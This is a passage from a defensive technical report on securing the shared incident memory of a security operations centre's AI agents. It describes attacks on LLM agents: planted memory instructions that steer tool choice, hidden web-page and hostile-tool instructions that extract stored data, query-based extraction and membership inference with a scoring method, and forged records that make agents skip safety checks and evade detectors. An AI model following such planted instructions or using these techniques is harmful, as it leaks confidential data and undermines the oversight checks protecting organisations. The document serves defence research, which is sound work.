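| Procedure | Agents repeat a harmful step, or skip a necessary one, in every similar case. | Each changed line, and a trial run on old cases | The person responsible for detection rules |
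| Contact | An analyst calls the intruder to verify the intruder's own story. | The company directory | The contact's manager or the directory's owner |
| Containment rule | Agents leave an intruder connected, or cut off a server the business needs. | The effect on users and the way to reverse it | The SOC manager and the system's owner |

Contacts are easy to overlook because they look harmless. If an intruder replaces the storage team's phone number in the memory, every later phone check with that team will confirm whatever the intruder wants.

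For procedures, a trial run can replace some of the human review. *PreAct* (2026), a design for agents that operate computers, turns completed tasks into small programs and reruns each one from a clean state before admitting it to memory. A SOC could similarly test a new triage procedure on old alerts. A successful run shows that the procedure works, but a procedure with a harmful step can also run successfully, so someone still has to read it.

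### Checking a memory and then freezing it

*VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested human review of memory in agents that edit Microsoft Office documents. The agent first builds a memory by practising on 50 tasks. Experts then correct or delete entries, and the memory stays frozen while the agent does real work.

On 36 PowerPoint tasks, OpenAI's computer-use model succeeded 25% of the time without a memory, about 47% with the memory it had built, and about 52% after the experts had checked that memory. Most of the gain came from the memory, and the experts' review added the equivalent of about two more successful tasks.

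The review mattered more for security. Nguyen and colleagues gave the agent 60 malicious instructions, such as one never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. Two automatic filters kept out 47. The other 13 reached the draft memory, and the reviewers removed them all.

That result is encouraging but somewhat optimistic. An attack counted as successful only if the stored text differed from the original by no more than two characters. The agent condenses what it learns, so it could have stored a reworded malicious rule that was never counted. The malicious instructions were also fairly blatant, and a reviewer would find a false backup schedule much harder to spot.

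The experts needed about 8 seconds per entry with a tool that highlighted doubtful phrases and 72 seconds with a spreadsheet, but they were checking advice about software they knew well. A SOC reviewer has to open a ticket, find the job definition and perhaps wait for another department to call back. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that an agent in constant use could produce thousands of memory events a day, far more than people can check.

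Freezing the agent's memory between releases works for procedures and containment rules, which a SOC can review together and release weekly like any other software change. It works less well for facts, which may change before the next release. If the storage team reschedules a backup job, a frozen memory will keep the old schedule until then. The SOC therefore needs a way to withdraw an entry immediately, while additions wait for review.

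### A month's work for the reviewers

To illustrate the workload, suppose that agents and analysts propose 1,000 entries in a month, 10 of them hostile. An automatic screen catches 80% of the hostile entries and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

- Hostile entries sent to a reviewer: 80% of 10 = 8
- Harmless entries sent to a reviewer: 5% of 990 = 49.5
- Total reviews: about 58
- Hostile entries that the screen admits: 2

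Only about one review in seven concerns a hostile entry. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take about 14 and a half hours a month. Even if the reviewers recognise all 8 hostile entries in those reviews, the memory gains 2 bad entries a month, or 24 a year.

The assumed 80% catch rate is also optimistic for the attacks that matter most. If 5 of the 10 hostile entries were plain false statements, which Karunanidhi's results suggest a screen will miss, the screen would catch 4 of the other 5. The memory would gain 6 bad entries instead of 2, and the reviewers would see nothing unusual.

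Mandatory review of the four kinds of entry in the table closes part of this gap. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 proposals are of these kinds. A person would then review at most 118 entries a month, which takes just under 30 hours. An attacker whose false exception passes the screen must still deceive a reviewer who checks it against other evidence. The hostile entries that still get in without review will be of kinds that should not be able to close an alert or change a response.

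Real attacks will probably be rarer than in this example. With one hostile proposal a month, the screen would still send reviewers about 50 harmless ones, and they could easily start approving them by habit. Requiring a link to the evidence on the review form helps, because reviewers then have to open something before they can approve an exception.

An intruder could also flood the queue with proposals. Limiting the number from each source makes this harder, although *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* points out that several attackers working together can get around such limits. When the queue is full, proposals should stay in quarantine. The SOC will then handle some repeated alerts by hand, which is much safer than admitting entries nobody has read.

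### The svc-backup exception at the gate

The table shows what happens if the agent proposes its original note from Tuesday night as an entry.

| Step | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The agent combined server logs with the analyst's record of a phone call. | The logs make the proposal untrusted until someone confirms it. |
| Facts and instructions | "Harmless" works as an instruction to close future alerts. | The software keeps the account, host and activity as facts and drops the word. |
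| Evidence | The job definition shows a backup between 02:00 and 03:00, but the proposal has no script hash. | It stays in quarantine until an analyst computes the hash from the approved script. |
| Conflicts | No existing entry contradicts it. | It passes. |
| Scope and expiry | The evidence covers one account, server, script and hour. | The software limits the entry to these and sets it to expire after 90 days. |
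| Decision | It is an exception. | It goes to an analyst who did not work on the case. |

The second analyst needs two independent confirmations. The job definition and the phone call both come from the storage team, so they count as one. A change record can provide the other if a different team examined and approved the backup job. If that team only filed the storage team's request, the record is not independent confirmation. Once the analyst has both confirmations, the analyst approves the exception and agents can start to use it. Until then, agents keep escalating the nightly alert.

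An intruder might leave a comment in a PowerShell script telling the agent to remember the activity as approved. This fails at the start, because the comment comes from a log and contains an instruction. The intruder's nightly disk check at 04:15 gets further, since the logs describe it accurately, but it fails when the reviewer looks for an authorisation and finds none.

A stolen analyst account is more dangerous, because the software labels the proposal as coming from a trusted user. The intruder must still get a second analyst's approval and produce a job definition and a change record, both of which ordinary analysts should not be able to edit.

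An intruder who controls a storage engineer's account could alter both the approved script and the job definition. The analyst would then compute the hash from the malicious version, and a call to the storage team might reach a colleague who sees the altered job and confirms it. The other team's change record is then the last check. If it includes the hash of the approved script, the hashes will differ and the exception will stay in quarantine. If it mentions only a nightly backup, the gate will admit the intruder's script.

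## How the memory leaks, and limiting who can read it

The write gate keeps false entries out of the memory, but it doesn't stop true ones from leaking. Agents that can read the svc-backup exception can repeat it in a chat, a report or a query to an outside service, and the tickets behind it contain much more than the backup schedule.

| Content | Who might want it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
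| Passwords and access keys pasted into tickets | An intruder | Log in, if nobody has changed them |
| Unpatched weaknesses | An intruder | Choose a way in that is known to work |
| Detection gaps, including exceptions | An intruder who is already inside | Work under the account and at the hour that agents ignore |
| Personal data, such as whose mailbox the SOC searched | Colleagues, journalists | Expose people who may have done nothing wrong |
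| Client names, at a managed security provider | Competitors, extortionists | Learn which companies have had a breach |
| Legal advice | People suing the company | Learn how its own lawyers rate its case |

An incident memory should never store passwords, which have no use there, but it has to store exceptions because agents need them every night. Protecting the memory therefore requires both removing some content and restricting who can read the rest.

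Preventing leaks and limiting who can read the memory both depend on knowing what it holds, which is hard with a purchased product. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, found a gap between the memories users can see and what the agents store. If analysts paste case notes into such an assistant, they can't rely on its list of saved memories to show what it has stored.

### Asking the agent for its memories

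The simplest way to read an agent's memory is to question the agent. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested this on two agents that save past requests and retrieve similar ones as examples for each new task. The attacker could only type questions, but well-designed questions made the agents retrieve and repeat private requests from earlier sessions. The researchers also built a method that generates such questions automatically and adapts them to how much the attacker knows about the agent.

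Each question returns only the few entries closest to it, so copying a whole store takes many different questions. *ADAM* (2026) describes an attack that chooses them by estimating what kinds of records the memory holds and using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to select the next question. A question with a predictable result has an entropy near zero, while one equally likely to return any of eight tickets has an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Favouring uncertain results moves the attacker away from records they already have. In its best result, the attack succeeded in 100% of attempts.

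*Spore* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack that extracts private information from users' interactions with a language model. The attack requires no training, and the paper presents it as a concern now that many people use personal assistants such as OpenClaw.

An attacker may not need to talk to the agent to extract its memory. Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes web pages with hidden instructions that trick a visiting agent into revealing stored user data. The article promotes Tencent's own scanner, but *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes a similar attack through a hostile tool. The tool's replies lead the agent to search its memory for one topic after another and send the results back in its next calls to the tool.

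These attacks matter to a SOC because its agents open phishing pages as part of their job. An attacker can use a hostile page to steal data from the incident memory if the agent that reads the page can also search the memory and send requests to the internet. The SOC can instead open the page in a separate session that has no access to the memory and returns only a fixed set of fields, such as the page's address and the brand it imitates.

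The best defense against leaks through ordinary questioning is to remove free search from agents that don't need it. A triage agent can submit an alert and have ordinary software return the matching exception, if there is one, so it can't ask for all exceptions about file servers. Investigators need free search, so their searches per session should be limited. If each search returns five entries, a limit of 20 searches means a session can leak at most 100 entries. That is 1% of an archive of 10,000 tickets but half of a store of 200 exceptions, so the smaller and more sensitive store needs a much lower limit.

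### Checking whether a known entry exists

An intruder who has seen the name svc-backup on FILE-07 can guess that the SOC has an exception for it and only needs to confirm the guess. A membership inference attack does this by testing whether a particular record is in a private collection.

Chen, Pang and Wang (2026), in *MRMMIA*, developed such an attack for chat agents with memory. The attacker starts with a candidate statement, and a language model writes five questions about its details, such as the time, the place and the object. Each question also asks how the agent knows. A second model compares each answer with the candidate statement and gives it a score. The attack averages the scores:

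membership score = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₅) ÷ 5

If the average reaches a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the memory holds the statement.

It is essential to ask the agent how it knows a detail, because it can often guess one from related memories, and a guess looks like a memory until the agent has to give its source. In one example, the memory recorded that a shopping app sends promotions and that the user checks her credit card balance in it. Asked what she uses the app for, the agent said that she also keeps up with the promotions, which was not in any entry. When it was asked for supporting information as well, the agent answered that she "likely" gets promotions there, and its reasoning showed that it was inferring.

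Chen, Pang and Wang tested the attack on two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, with three collections of conversations. They set the threshold so that only 1% of statements that were not in memory would count as present. Using only the agent's answers, the attack identified between 45% and 91% of the stored statements. Without the request for a source, it identified none at that threshold.

They also tried a defence that many product teams would try first, telling the agent in its system prompt that its memories were private and that it must not reveal, confirm or deny them. On one collection with Mem0, the share of stored statements that the attack identified fell only from 72.1% to 68.9%.

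Suppose an intruder tests 500 guesses about accounts and servers, and the SOC holds exceptions for 10 of them. At the 72.1% rate, the attack finds about 7 of the 10. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 490, or about 5, so more than half of the intruder's 12 hits are real gaps in the SOC's attention. But the search takes 2,500 questions, which a SOC should notice if it logs them.

A real attempt would probably do worse. In the main tests, the attacker already had the exact wording of the statement, the conversations were about everyday life, and the agent ran on a small model with 7 billion parameters. An intruder could guess the wording of the original svc-backup note fairly closely, but not the script hash in the structured record.

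The failure of the system prompt suggests that any entry in the context window can affect the answer, even when the agent has been told to keep it secret. Not retrieving the entry for that person prevents this, because the answer then cannot depend on it. Refusals can also leak information, because "you may not see this entry" confirms that the entry exists. The *memorywire* review interface gives the same reason for every refused action, so an operator cannot tell whether the entry is missing or belongs to another agent.

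Access rules cannot stop an intruder from testing the SOC itself by running a harmless script as svc-backup and waiting to see whether anyone reacts. Narrow exceptions help because a script with the wrong hash will still be escalated to an analyst.

### One search across several clients

A pooled memory can disclose one client's entries to another even without an attacker. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested this in a simulated shop, where an agent handled 115 customer requests using notes from 910 earlier sessions. For 86 of the requests, the top five search results included another customer's record.

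The agent did no measurable harm with them. It completed about as many tasks as it did without a memory, and it opened other customers' accounts no more often. But the paper mainly covers cases where agents do misuse another user's credentials, and it warns against treating the shop result as evidence of safety. For a managed security provider, the disclosure itself is harmful, because each client expects the provider to keep its incidents out of work for other clients.

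Separate stores and ownership filters keep other clients' entries out of the search. With a check on returned content, the software searches everything, then removes other clients' entries before the model reads the results.

Relying on that check alone can leave out useful entries. Suppose a search returns five entries and three belong to other clients. The check removes those three and leaves two, although the client may have had three more useful entries in sixth, seventh and eighth place. With a filter applied beforehand, the search would have returned those as well. There is also a security reason to filter first. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites work by Namboothiri, who argues that permission checks must come before any component that has learned its behaviour from data, such as an embedding model. According to Namboothiri, systems that retrieve first and filter afterwards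 expose unauthorised content by design.

*AIM* (2026), a memory framework for several agents and users, enforces permissions in the search index, so one user's search cannot reach another user's private memories. A provider can also check the results for entries with the wrong client label, but that check should only be a backup.

Every other way of reading an entry needs the same rule. In MemClaw, agents could fetch other teams' entries by ID because the lookup function checked only the client organisation, not the agent making the request. After the operators fixed the function, Margalit and colleagues repeated the forbidden request 36 times, and it failed every time. A SOC should list every function that returns an entry, including exports, backups and debugging tools, and test each one with an account that should get nothing.

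Retrieval logs used for debugging need the same restrictions as the memory. When Chen, Pang and Wang let their attacker see which entries the agent had retrieved, as a developer with access to the logs might, the attack identified 86–99% of stored statements.

An agent should have no access to memory without explicit permission. In its guidance for agent developers, AWS recommends giving each agent its own role that allows access only to the sections of memory the agent needs and denies all others by default. It also advises developers to repeat the limit in the agent's code, so that one mistake doesn't expose the whole store. Likewise, the software should treat an individual entry as private if its sharing policy is missing or malformed.

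### Leaks between agents and tools

Checking only what agents tell people misses most leaks of sensitive data. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five language models in 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. Private information leaked into the final answer at a rate of 43.2% with a single agent and 27.2% with a coordinator and several worker agents. When the researchers also counted messages between the agents and entries in their shared memory, the multi-agent rate rose to 68.9%.

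The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current rates may differ. The gap between the two counts is more informative than either rate, because it shows that a review of final reports would have missed more than half of the exposure.

The *AgentLeak* figures leave out tool calls, which may leak more. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compared eight frameworks for running teams of agents. Leakage rates were highest in what agents sent to tools and what the tools returned, followed by files the agents produced, messages between agents, and shared memory. Answers to users leaked far less. Excluding disclosures that the scenario's rules allowed changed the overall rate by only 0.19 percentage points, so few of the disclosures were permitted.

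Many SOC tools belong to other companies. Suppose the agent on the FILE-07 case checks whether a script is malicious by sending the full PowerShell command to an outside reputation service. The command may include the server's name, the backup destination and a password. The agent only needed to send the script's hash. A small program between the agent and the tool can enforce this by accepting only a 64-character hash.

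Free-text messages between agents are harder to restrict. The Analyze agent could send its whole case file to the Report agent when two sentences would do. The SOC can replace such messages with forms that have only the fields the receiving agent needs, but these will miss details nobody thought to include. Fewer connections between agents also help. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues planted personal data in one agent's memory and had another agent try to extract it over several rounds of conversation. They describe the pattern of connections as a basic factor in how much data leaks. This supports the division of access in AgenticCyOps, although the Report agent can still leak whatever it is allowed to read.

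### Permissions that change during a case

A fixed list of readers soon goes out of date. An analyst joins an inquiry for a week and then moves to another team, or a client ends its contract. During an investigation of an employee, people who can normally read every ticket may have to lose access to one temporarily.

Collaborative Memory, a design that Rezazadeh and colleagues published in 2025, has one private and one shared level of storage and records permissions in bipartite graphs, according to *AIM*. A bipartite graph has two groups of points, here users and agents, and lines only between the groups. A line from an analyst to the investigating agent means the analyst may use that agent. According to *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, the permissions in these graphs change over time, each fragment of memory carries a record of its origin, and separate policies for reading and writing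 determine which filtered view of the memory is available.

Suppose an analyst works on the inquiry into an employee from Monday to Friday. On Friday evening, a manager removes the line in the graph between the analyst and the agent assigned to the inquiry. If the analyst searches on Saturday, the software uses Saturday's graph and returns nothing from the inquiry, not even the entries she could read on Thursday. Removing the line ends her access without anyone having to edit each entry.

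This works only if the software checks permissions each time someone reads an entry. Saved search results have to expire when permissions change, because a result saved on Thursday would still show her the old view. Changing permissions also doesn't remove anything she copied into another ticket. If an agent used the inquiry to write a summary on Wednesday, the summary needs its own restrictions.

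Tight permissions can make a memory useless, so a SOC has to measure both how much the memory leaks and how useful it remains. *GateMem* (2026) does this for memories that several people share, using 91 long episodes with several participants and 2,218 hidden checkpoints. Some checkpoints test whether the agent gives authorised people useful answers. Others test whether it withholds information from people who should not have it, and whether deleted information stays unavailable.

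An agent that refuses every request would do well on secrecy but fail on usefulness, while one that answers everyone would be useful but leak secrets. The researchers found a consistent tension among the three goals across the memory designs and models they tested. A product's score for accurate recall is therefore weak evidence of whether it suits a SOC, where the people asking have different access rights.

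### Why a summary needs the restrictions of all its sources

A summary can disclose a restricted case without quoting it. "Two employees in finance are under investigation" contains no name, password or address that a filter would recognise, but it reveals the inquiry. The safest rule is that only people who may read every source may read the summary:

readers of the summary = readers of source 1 ∩ readers of source 2 ∩ … ∩ readers of source n

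The symbol ∩ means the people or agents in both groups. Suppose an agent summarises three tickets from one month. All 12 SOC analysts and the Report agent may read the svc-backup ticket and a phishing ticket. Only two of the analysts may read the third ticket, which is about the finance employees. Only those two analysts may then read the summary. If the Report agent needs a summary, the software has to produce a separate one from the first two tickets.

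*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) tested a rule of this kind for company data. In its simulation, several departments save and reuse database query results. An ordinary shared memory that checked only the content of a saved result repeatedly gave departments results based on data they had no right to query. When the memory also checked which data each result came from, the leaks stopped in both database designs tested, over 60 runs in total. A system with no memory also leaked nothing, but it couldn't reuse any results.

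The simulation contained no language model and always had a complete record of where each result came from, so it shows only that the rule works if the SOC knows every source. As with trust labels, the software should therefore count everything in the agent's context window as a source, and apply the strictest restriction if it has no record of the sources.

This will restrict some summaries far more than necessary. An agent that reads one confidential ticket in the morning and stays in the same session all day will produce notes that almost nobody can open. Starting a new session for each level of confidentiality prevents most of this.

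Some people also need summaries of sources they aren't allowed to read. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that a project manager's agent could see high-level summaries of a developer's work without the code behind them. A SOC manager may need the same for incidents. But shortening a text doesn't necessarily make it suitable for a wider audience, so software shouldn't widen access automatically. A person with access to all the sources should read the summary and approve its release to named readers, and the approval should apply only to that version.

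Even a count of incidents can leak information. If the SOC manager announces three serious incidents in a month and the report describes two, the reader knows that somebody withheld the third. The total in the report should come from the same tickets as the descriptions.

### Removing secrets before storage

An entry can't leak a secret it never contained, so software can search each proposed entry for passwords, access keys and personal data before it reaches the store. If the software finds a working password, someone should change the password as well as delete it from the entry, because it has already appeared in the ticket. The entry can then record, for example, that the svc-backup password appeared in a log and that the storage team replaced it, without including the password.

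Names and addresses are harder to handle because an investigator may need them. The crude solution is masking, which replaces each one with the same row of asterisks. *MemPrivacy* (2026) instead uses typed placeholders, which are labels that show what kind of detail was removed. Software on the user's device finds sensitive details and replaces each with a placeholder, so only the labelled text goes to the cloud service that manages the memory. When an answer comes back, the software restores the original values.

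With masking, a line from the FILE-07 case might read "*** logged in to *** and opened a file belonging to ***". With typed placeholders, it would read "ACCOUNT-1 logged in to HOST-1 and opened a file belonging to PERSON-1". A model can reason about the second version because it shows that an account, a server and a person were involved, and that the same account appears again ten lines later.

*MemPrivacy* reports that its placeholders preserved the usefulness of a personal assistant's memory much better than masking did. Investigators have different needs, and placeholders have several drawbacks for them.

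- **Matches across cases.** If numbering starts again in each ticket, ACCOUNT-1 may be svc-backup in one case and an employee in another. Keeping the same label for the same account everywhere solves this, but then anyone with access to the labelled text can collect everything about PERSON-1 and perhaps work out who it is.
- **Clues inside the value.** An attacker may register an address that differs from a supplier's by one letter. After both become placeholders, the resemblance is gone.
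- **Search by value.** An analyst who wants every case involving FILE-07 has to go through the software that translates names into labels. If that service is down during an incident, the archive is much harder to use.

The table that links labels to real values also becomes an attractive target, so it needs its own credentials and tighter access controls than the entries.

File hashes, malicious domains and attackers' IP addresses should usually stay unmasked. The case memory in *Giving an AI SOC a Memory* finds old cases by matching such details exactly, so masking them would leave it with little to search.

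Stricter filtering generally makes memory less useful. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) studied conversations over many sessions and found that memory improved the agents' answers but also increased the amount of private information that leaked. A moderate filter reduced leakage, and the answers remained better than those of an agent without memory. A strict filter lowered the quality of the answers almost to that of an agent without memory. A SOC that filters out every account and server name could likewise end up maintaining a memory that provides little benefit.

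Summarising memories can also remove secrets from them. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that summarising substantially reduced the recovery of planted secrets, though the agent remembered its user slightly less well. This is useful for background notes but a poor way to protect an exception, because dropping a detail such as the server's name could extend the exception to every machine. Copies of the original text may also remain elsewhere after summarising or deletion.

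### Partners, regulators and courts

Some incident knowledge has to leave the company. SOCs exchange warnings with partners and usually use the Traffic Light Protocol to state how widely a warning may be shared. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, published version 2.0 in 2022. The sender chooses one of five labels.

| Label | Who may receive the information | What it means for an incident memory |
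|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people to whom the sender gave it | Keep it out of shared memory, because every new reader is a new recipient. |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A company can store it for its own SOC. A managed provider may not use it in work for clients. |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A provider can share it with the clients it concerns. |
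| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not public channels | Agents can share it with trusted partners, but not post it publicly. |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | It needs no restriction on readers. |

The label tells people how to handle information, but nothing technical enforces it. An agent might read "TLP:AMBER+STRICT" at the top of a report, save only the third paragraph and lose the label. So the software should store the label as a separate field and use it to set who can read the entry. A summary takes the strictest label among its sources. Anyone who wants to share the information more widely must ask the original sender, so the entry also needs to record who that was.

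Courts can order a company to disclose a document no matter how it is labeled. In 2019, an intruder took data on about 100 million people in the United States from the bank Capital One. The bank's outside lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and customers suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report. Capital One argued that the report was protected as work product, a category in US law for documents prepared because of litigation.

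A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over its incident report in May 2020, in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, and a district judge upheld the order a month later. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work before the breach. The magistrate judge concluded that the bank would have obtained much the same report without any lawsuit, so involving lawyers was not enough to make it confidential. The bank had also given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

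Other courts may decide differently, and the rules outside the United States vary. But an agent's memory entries are even more routine than Mandiant's report, since the agent writes them for every case and the SOC uses them daily. A company should assume that an opposing lawyer may read them. Entries should record what happened and the evidence for it, and leave out speculation about who was to blame. Legal advice belongs in the lawyers' own system, where no security agent can search it. If agents copy legal advice into a shared store, the company may find it harder to argue that it was confidential.

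### Who sees which part of the svc-backup record

The structured svc-backup record has eight fields, and few readers need all of them. The table compares a triage agent that has submitted a matching alert, an agent that writes the monthly report for managers, and an agent working for another client of the same security provider.

| Field | Triage agent | Report writer | Another client's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
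| Account | Yes, since it is already in the alert | "A service account" | Nothing |
| Host | Yes, since it is already in the alert | "A file server" | Nothing |
| Script hash | Only that it matches | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hours | Only that the alert falls within them | Nothing | Nothing |
| Owner | Yes, so that it can direct a question to the storage team | Nothing | Nothing |
| Evidence link | The ticket number, with separate permission needed to open the ticket | The ticket number | Nothing |
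| Sensitivity | Yes, so that its own notes get the same restriction | Yes, for the same reason | Nothing |
| Expiry date | Only that the record is still valid | Nothing | Nothing |

Ordinary software compares the fields and returns the result to the triage agent, which receives almost no new information. Someone who tricks the agent into revealing its context therefore gets one match and no list of other exceptions. A human analyst with the right permission can open the full record.

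When the report-writing agent needs to explain why a nightly alert caused no action, it can use a fixed sentence, such as "An approved scheduled job on a file server triggered this alert." Because that sentence comes from a restricted record, a person has to approve its wording for the wider audience, but they can do so once for all similar cases. If the agent writes its own version and adds the hour or the account, the approval no longer applies.

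The other client's agent should get the same reply as it would if the record did not exist. That client may well have its own account called svc-backup, in which case the agent should find only that client's exception.

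## Using a remembered incident in a live decision

Some bad entries will get past the gate. In the invented month of proposals, between two and six did. The SOC therefore also has to limit how much a retrieved entry can influence how a live alert is handled.

### How one entry can choose the tools

An agent's control flow is which tools it calls and in what order. In a memory control-flow attack, an attacker plants a standing instruction such as "always use tool X" in the agent's memory, and the agent follows it in later tasks, even if the user has asked for something else.

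In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested these attacks on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took 36 tools from each of two widely used toolkits for building agents and gave every tool a safe version and a risky one. After planting the instruction, they cleared the conversation so that it remained only in the agent's memory, then gave the agent an ordinary task.

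The agents never chose the risky tool when their memory was empty or held only harmless entries. With the planted entry, they chose it in 97.2–100% of tasks, even though the tool's name and description marked it as harmful. Adding 100 harmless entries lowered the rate only to 91.7–100%. In another test, the planted entry made agents carry out steps in an unsafe order in 52.8–69.4% of tasks. In a SOC, this would be like closing the alert on FILE-07 before checking the script.

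Correcting the agent in conversation had no lasting effect. In every trial, the agent returned to the risky tool once a later task retrieved the entry. A lasting fix therefore requires someone to change the entry.

As another defence, Xu and colleagues stored the developer's rules separately from users' preferences and told the agent that the rules always take precedence. With Claude, this cut the attack's success rate to 2.8% (one task out of 36) in one toolkit, but only to 58.3% in the other. With Gemini in the second toolkit, the rate stayed at 100%. The agents often had both the rule and the preference in context but followed the preference.

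The agents tested were general assistants, and the planted entries were commands, which a write gate should refuse, so the results don't show how strongly a false fact would steer a security agent. The default prompt also told the agents to put stored preferences first, but the attack success rate stayed at 94.4% or higher when that sentence was removed. The results still show that a priority rule written in the prompt is too weak to protect an important decision.

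### Comparing retrieved entries with one another

Some defences examine the entries a search returns as a group and try to neutralise any bad ones before the agent acts. Most of these defences depend on good entries outnumbering bad ones. A SOC can't rely on that, because an intruder or a repeated mistake may have produced most of the similar cases, and a rare incident may have only one precedent.

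*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) makes the agent reason from each retrieved entry separately. For each entry, the model explains what the entry implies for the current task, and the software reduces the explanation to a short chain of linked items, such as "svc-backup, runs, approved script". The software then scores how far each chain departs from the rest and drops any entry whose score is above a threshold. It saves the rejected chains in a second store as "lessons". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with those lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one.

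*A-MemGuard* tested this defense against AgentPoison, the attack that edits an agent's database, on an agent that answers questions about health records. With GPT-4o-mini and one search method, attack success fell from 100% to 2.1% when measured at retrieval, and from 100% to 36.2% when measured at the end of the task. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract claims a reduction of over 95%, which fits only the retrieval measure. The end-of-task measure is the one that matters for a SOC, and with the defense in place it ranged from 6.4% to 36.2% across the four combinations of model and search method.

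In the same GPT-4o-mini test, the defence lowered accuracy on harmless health-records questions from 83.0% to 71.3%, although it raised accuracy on a different set of questions.

The comparison worked better with more entries. With a small Llama model, the attack succeeded in 42.1% of tasks when the agent retrieved two entries and in 4.3% when it retrieved eight. An agent will easily find eight relevant cases for a common phishing alert but only one for the company's second ransomware attack, and adding unrelated cases won't produce a meaningful majority.

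With a single entry, there is nothing to compare. *MemForm* (2026), which tests how agents form memories, uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check in this case and passes the record on without declaring it safe. A SOC needs to keep skipped checks distinct from passed ones, since an agent that sees no warning may assume that the entry passed.

A poisoned majority is worse because the comparison then favours the attacker. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) planted forged records of the agent having already carried out a safety check, along with other records that appeared to confirm them. On a health-records task, the agent skipped the check in all 50 trials with each of three models, and A-MemGuard made no difference.

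The same attack was weaker when the agent also had other evidence. With A-MemGuard on, it succeeded in 46% of trials on a question-answering task, where the agent could also read two relevant passages, and in 38% on a shopping task, where it could also see three product listings. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that agents making yes-or-no decisions may be more vulnerable. Choosing whether to close or escalate an alert is close to such a decision, which is a reason to show the agent the current logs alongside the remembered incident.

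Their own defence checks how a record is written for signs of forgery. It stopped every attempt on the health-records task, but in a preliminary test it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and reworded the records. The attack also assumes that the attacker can write to the store and label the records as the agent's own, which a gate with authenticated channels should prevent. But a false majority can form without an attacker. The thirty closures that all came from one mistake about svc-backup would easily pass A-MemGuard's comparison.

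A filter that removes entries which disagree with the rest may also remove a true one. Suppose a search about svc-backup returns seven closed alerts and one confirmed intrusion. The filter might remove the intrusion, the case the agent most needs to see, because it differs from the other seven.

*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) examines who wrote the entries and when. Its first check, which doesn't use a language model, flags a group of retrieved entries if many come from the same writer, arrived in a burst, or were written in similar contexts. Clean groups pass, and a language model judges the borderline ones. In tests with 12 attacks, the median share of attacks detected rose from 30% to 100%, with 67.8% fewer calls to the model.

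To limit false alarms, they calibrate the judge on harmless groups. The limit on the false-positive rate is:

α + 1 ÷ (N + 1) ≈ 0.082

Here α is the error rate the designers accept, and N is the number of calibration examples. The limit holds on average, provided new groups resemble the calibration groups. A SOC with 200 retrievals a day could therefore see up to about 16 false flags, or four hours of work at 15 minutes each.

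This method works best where A-MemGuard works worst, when an attacker plants many entries quickly, because that leaves a pattern. An attacker who adds one entry every two weeks from different accounts may leave none. A single entry is also hard to catch because only the model can judge it. Llama 3.1 70B caught just 31% of bad entries when judging them one by one, and a smaller Mistral model caught none. A SOC would also have to recalibrate the first check, because legitimate notes arrive in bursts after a major incident, often from the same analyst.

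*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method that limits a malicious passage's influence without trying to identify the passage. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A malicious passage can affect its own group's answer but not the other groups' answers. One version counts the keywords in these answers and gives only the frequent ones to the model for its final answer.

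A simplified vote shows why this allows a guarantee. Suppose an agent considers ten entries separately, and seven support escalation while three support closure. If an attacker replaces one honest entry, the vote is at worst six to four, and the agent still escalates. If the attacker replaces two, the vote can be tied at five to five, so escalation is no longer guaranteed.

For each question, the certificate guarantees a minimum answer quality, whatever the malicious passages contain, as long as there are no more than a stated number of them. On questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. It could certify a correct answer for 38% of the questions. The main tests allowed one malicious passage among ten, so the certificate would not cover a memory where an intruder had planted several entries on the same subject.

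Xiang and colleagues explain that the problem can be solved only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, even a person could not find the right answer from the passages alone. The certificate also counts each passage separately, so ten tickets that copy one wrong closure count as ten passages.

Later methods refine how answers are combined. *ReliabilityRAG* prioritises more reliable documents, so a SOC could rank the storage team's job definition above an old ticket. Tan, Zheng and colleagues observe in *PRA-RAG* that existing defences are unreliable when the model knows little about the retrieved text's subject. This is the case for most local facts in a SOC, since a model has no independent knowledge of something like svc-backup.

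| Defence | Most similar entries are false | Only one relevant entry exists |
|---|---|---|
| A-MemGuard | The false entries become the consensus. | It has nothing to compare and must skip the check. |
| MemShield | It may detect a burst or shared writer, but a patient attacker can avoid both. | The model has to judge the entry alone, which it does badly. |
| RobustRAG | It can guarantee nothing. | It can guarantee nothing if that entry is the false one. |

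These comparisons can catch an isolated bad entry for a common alert. They give little protection for rare incidents, and after a long campaign of false entries, they may make the agent more confident in the wrong verdict.

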